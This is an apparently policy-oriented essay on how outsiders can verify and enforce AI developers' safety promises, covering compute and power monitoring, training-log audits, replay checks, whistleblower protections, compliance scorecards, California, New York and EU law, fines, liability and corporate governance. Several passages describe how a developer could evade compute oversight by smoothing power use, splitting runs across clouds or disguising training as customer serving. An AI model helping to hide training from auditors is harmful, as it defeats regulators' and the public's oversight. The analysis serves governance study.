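Electricity use is harder to conceal than chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts. Power companies can measure that, and researchers at groups such as Epoch AI already estimate the capacity of big data centres from satellite images and building permits. But the largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts, so outsiders could easily miss a 40-megawatt run among the other work there.

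A power meter also gives only a rough idea of what the chips are doing. In pre-training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, which makes a site's power use swing. Power use is usually smoother when the chips are serving customers. But a developer could smooth out the swings of a training run, and some operators have good reason to do so anyway, to protect their equipment and the grid.

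In 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a scheme in which a developer logs every computing job and an outside auditor checks the totals. For a declared training run, the auditor can use the standard formula to check that the number of operations matches the model's size and the amount of training data. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as privileged employees, so that they could confirm that computing labelled as customer service was used for that.

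A dishonest developer could falsify the log. Under one proposed safeguard, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, which makes later tampering detectable. The inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results match. If the developer has faked 50 of 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 60, the inspector has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. Repeating that many takes about 6% of the computing used in the original run. The same training can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to decide how closely the results must match.

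A chip could also produce a record of its work, signed with a secret key built into the hardware. Some data-centre chips can already use such a key to prove that they are genuine and running approved low-level software, but they can't prove whether a job trained a model or served customers, or which model it produced. Chips or attached devices that reported this reliably would make a compute cap far easier to enforce, but someone would have to design them, install them in large numbers and protect them from owners with the skill and money to tamper with them.

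Outsiders can already count chips, estimate power use and audit company logs, though audits need the developer's consent or a law requiring them. Repeating parts of a frontier training run and using hardware attestation to verify workloads are still proposals.

All these methods work best against one enormous training run. As algorithms improve, a given capability needs fewer chips, and a group of 800 chips is much less conspicuous than one of 29,000. A developer could also spread the work across several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the whole. It could also disguise the work, and reinforcement learning is the easiest part to disguise because the model spends much of that time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers.

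Inspectors who search for small jobs also face many false alarms. If a developer runs 10,000 jobs a week and an automated check wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms a week. If the check also flagged a single disguised job, reviewers would have to distinguish it from those 100.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can recognise a disguised run because they know what the work is for. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power, though it would prefer auditors as well.

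A breach is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. If only ten know, the chance drops to 26%. Employees' decisions are not independent in practice, because they share a culture and often own shares that would lose value in a scandal. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know, so this check will weaken while internal use becomes more dangerous.

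California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against some employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a forbidden training run may not qualify. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the protected recipients.

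OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows why that last gap matters. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

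The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. An AI company legitimately needs to protect secrets, including from careless disclosure to people it trusts. But the dismissals may discourage other employees from reporting breaches even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they can't see the evidence either. In the example with 50 witnesses, if each person's chance of reporting fell from 3% to 1%, the chance that anyone reported the breach would fall from 78% to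 39%.

Five weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, and its published protocols include a section on discussions with employees. A developer that wants evaluators to learn from its staff should state in writing which evaluators employees may talk to, what employees may share without asking, and who outside their chain of command will decide disputed cases.

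## How often promises are kept and what breaking one costs

Catching a developer breaking its word achieves little for an outsider unless the developer faces consequences. Researchers have tried to count how often AI companies keep their promises, but nearly all the promises they could score were to test, secure or report on models. Few promises to hold back have ever required a developer to do so.

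### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

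A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, but they had promised the White House only to protect the weights, not to publish how they did it. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models.

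The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 deal more directly with restraint. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Under the text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

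Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original 16 had missed some part of the commitment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

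By the end of 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents, and six companies had published nothing, including Mistral in France and all three Chinese signatories. So 60% eventually kept a promise that only required them to write a framework. No tracker could score the promise not to build a model, because that would require evidence that a company had crossed its own threshold without adequate safeguards.

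*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was a matter of choice. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than it promised.

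The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest scorecard. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ on plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

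eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores behind the top grades as 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI, out of roughly four. That gap may mean little. Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages.

The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The wording had become weaker, but the experts considered evidence only up to 3 June, two months before OpenAI halted some of its training and five months before Anthropic delayed its next run. Companies can retreat from a written promise and show more restraint in the same year, and a yearly scorecard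 will include only what happens before its cutoff.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. It set up a team for this work under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

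OpenAI said the pledge had never been limited to one team. In August 2024 Sam Altman described it as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI dedicated the computing to the problem of superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. But "safety efforts" is a broader category that could include filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

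*Fortune*'s sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power each year, a twentieth each year, or very little until the fourth year. The base for the percentage was also unclear, because the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 soon became a small part of what it owned. If its total tripled each year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only about 2% of the total two years later. OpenAI has never published an account of how much computing power it put toward the promise, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept it. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could still settle the matter by publishing an account.

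### Two reports that did not arrive

Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for all significant new models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card (a short document on a model's abilities and risks) when the model became generally available. It published a brief card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and more detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

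OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without publishing a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it "is not a frontier model".

OpenAI had a better excuse than Google, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than models OpenAI had already tested and described, although businesses were going to build products on it. Google's explanation is weak, because the public could use its "experimental" model from the first day and misuse it just as easily as a finished product. Both companies avoided their commitment to the White House by deciding for themselves which releases it covered. Neither paid a fine, because the commitment carried no penalty.

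### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

California and New York have since given such promises some legal force. Each state requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The European Union relies on the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
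|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed for models over 10²⁵ operations |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries where needed, with the full texts going to the EU's AI Office |
| Duty to follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
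| Duty when it changes the text | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record what changed and why, and send it to the AI Office within five working days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office for filings | European Commission |

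*California SB 53* (2025) requires only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have a framework. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public can't read them. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework. Including "misleading" is valuable because an accurate statement can still give the wrong impression. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

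Google's excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the release was experimental, would no longer work for a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report no later than when it makes a new frontier model available to others, even if it calls the release experimental. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, would still work for any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because the law does not count those as frontier models. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models were below that threshold. A company can therefore launch one of the most capable models in the world without being required by SB 53 to publish a report on it.

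The rule on changing a framework is also weak. A developer that makes a "material modification" has up to 30 days afterwards to publish its reasons, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. A company could loosen a clause, release the model that the old clause would have held back, and publish its justification after the model had been on sale for weeks.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, often word for word. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the main differences are that developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a state agency can write further rules, and the Act does not protect whistleblowers. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Congress could also override both state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered measures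 against state AI laws that he considered excessive.

The European penalties are far larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office can demand documents, examine models and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Act also lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. The Commission describes a year of technical talks with developers before its powers began, so it will probably negotiate before it fines anyone.

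### A fine and a delayed release

Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, and a new model would raise that by 10%. Each week of delay costs about $115 million in sales. If the developer's framework requires a two-week wait and the developer releases the model anyway, it gains about $230 million in sales.

California's maximum fine would equal about an hour and a half of the extra sales. If a court counted each day of the two weeks as a separate violation, the fines would total $14 million, or 6% of the gain, so a selfish developer would break the promise even if it were certain to be caught. In the EU, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.8 billion, which would deter the developer if it thought the chance of paying was above 13%. Skipping a six-week delay would gain it about $690 million, so the chance would have to be above 38%.

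Running a model costs money, so profits, and the temptation they create, are smaller than these sales figures suggest. The $14 million would matter only if profits were less than one-sixteenth of sales.

Legislators chose these low limits. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. PYMNTS reported that New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even $30 million would have been less than two days of the extra sales in this example. New York's revision of the Act also removed a more important provision, which forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision was a deployment hold written into law.

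### Regulators and courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already pursue companies for deceiving consumers, so it needs no special AI law to act on a broken promise. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

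For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's conduct and imposes a fine only if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could turn an AI developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty that lasts for many years. But the FTC would first have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them. That is easier with a claim such as "we test every model before release" than with a commitment to pause training, which few customers have read.

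California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI could have faced that accusation even if it had never written a framework, so liability for harm gives a developer no reason to avoid promises in general. Its lawyers may still worry that a detailed framework will help a court establish what the company knew.

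Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If one of its models caused a catastrophe as costly as Covid-19, at $13.8 trillion, the company's entire value would cover about an eighth of the damage.

### Statements to investors

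Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 exposed it to a much larger penalty. When a company sells shares to the public, American law holds it responsible for any material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration documents, even an unintentional one. Buyers can recover the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If it emerged that the documents had misdescribed its safety work and the price fell to $73 as a result, the buyers' losses could total up to $9.8 billion.

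This probably helps explain why Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, while giving the public no comparable notice. For statements made after the listing, including those in risk reports, investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Regulators can also act. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed.

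Investor lawsuits are a poor tool for making a developer hold back, because they protect people who lose money on shares. A company can satisfy the law by warning that it may change or abandon its safety commitments at any time. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements, such as a promise to put safety first, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on them. And a share price may rise when a company breaks a promise to wait, leaving shareholders no loss to sue over.

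### Boards, trustees and staff

A developer's own structure can restrain it without a lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interest. Under Delaware law, shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue if the directors fail to do so, but courts give directors wide discretion in how they balance the two. The legal form doesn't oblige Anthropic's board to order a costly pause, but it makes one easier to defend than it would be for an ordinary company's board.

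Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more unusual check. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. A board they had chosen could replace a chief executive who broke a promise. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is therefore better able to resist pressure from executives than from most of the owners acting together.

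In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, with most of the board replaced. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last over the opposition of staff and investors. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including a halt to a release. That power is harder to remove than a commitment in the company's own safety framework, because OpenAI cannot quietly rewrite an agreement with two states.

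Elsewhere, internal oversight is limited. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's safety advisers, and finds it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. In a 2024 open letter, cited in another California State Assembly analysis, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough.

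Staff can punish a broken promise by leaving, and the best researchers are hard to replace. Leike's departure visibly harmed OpenAI, since he moved to Anthropic and made the dispute over computing power public. But this threat is limited. Those who care most about a broken promise leave first, so the people who remain are less likely to object to the next one. Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. And in the 2023 revolt nearly the whole workforce sided with the chief executive against the board.

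### Why enforcement rewards vague wording

Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models. The first had promised to stop if novices using its model completed 40% of a laboratory exercise, and released the model even though they did. The second had written only that it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate". Under SB 53, only the first has broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise every developer to word its commitments as vaguely as the second did.

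Stelling and colleagues found phrases of this sort in most frameworks, applied to important acts such as pausing development. They wrote before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have been the only cause. The worry is better supported by what happened in December 2025, just before the law took effect, when Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic did this openly, and it is probably legal. But people who discuss Anthropic's promises usually have the voluntary policy in mind rather than the one it wrote for California to enforce.

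In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. *Fortune* reported OpenAI's reply that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI may have meant that, but a company that can explain what its own ambiguous rules meant will rarely lose such an argument.

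A precise promise can, however, win over customers, recruits and regulators in a way that a vague one can't, and a developer that wants rivals to reciprocate has to tell them what it will do. But these benefits are uncertain and slow to arrive, while the legal risk is immediate.

Demanding better promises is part of the remedy. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report what they have done, for example six months after signing. Legislators could go further and require every framework to state what triggers it, what the developer promises to do, the condition for resuming, who judges, and how the framework can be changed. Leaving any of these out would itself be a violation. Courts could read an ambiguous clause against the company that wrote it, as they often do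 with insurance policies. Lower penalties for developers that promptly admit a breach would make ambitious promises less risky.

A company can still make precise promises that commit it to very little. Preventing this requires laws that impose duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation: compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits of models, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

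The first three would mainly produce better evidence. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared the testing he wants to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would test each model above a computing threshold. Developers would also have to meet security standards for their weights and report serious incidents promptly. These rules would apply equally to developers regardless of what they had promised.

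The fourth principle would limit conduct by requiring every frontier developer to observe a waiting period, which a developer could not escape by writing a weaker framework. The fifth would give government a part in setting the overall rate of progress. It is the most ambitious of the five and the hardest to turn into a rule a court could apply, because people still disagree about how to measure progress.

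Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he would not let compliance with it shield a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the duty. A $1 million fine would deter a developer from breaking a speed limit no better than it deters one from breaking a promise. Legislators could set fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does, or give a regulator the power to take the model off the market, with the safeguards against political misuse that Amodei asks for. In the two-week delay example, an order to stop selling the model for a month would cost the developer about $500 million, more than twice what it gained by releasing early.
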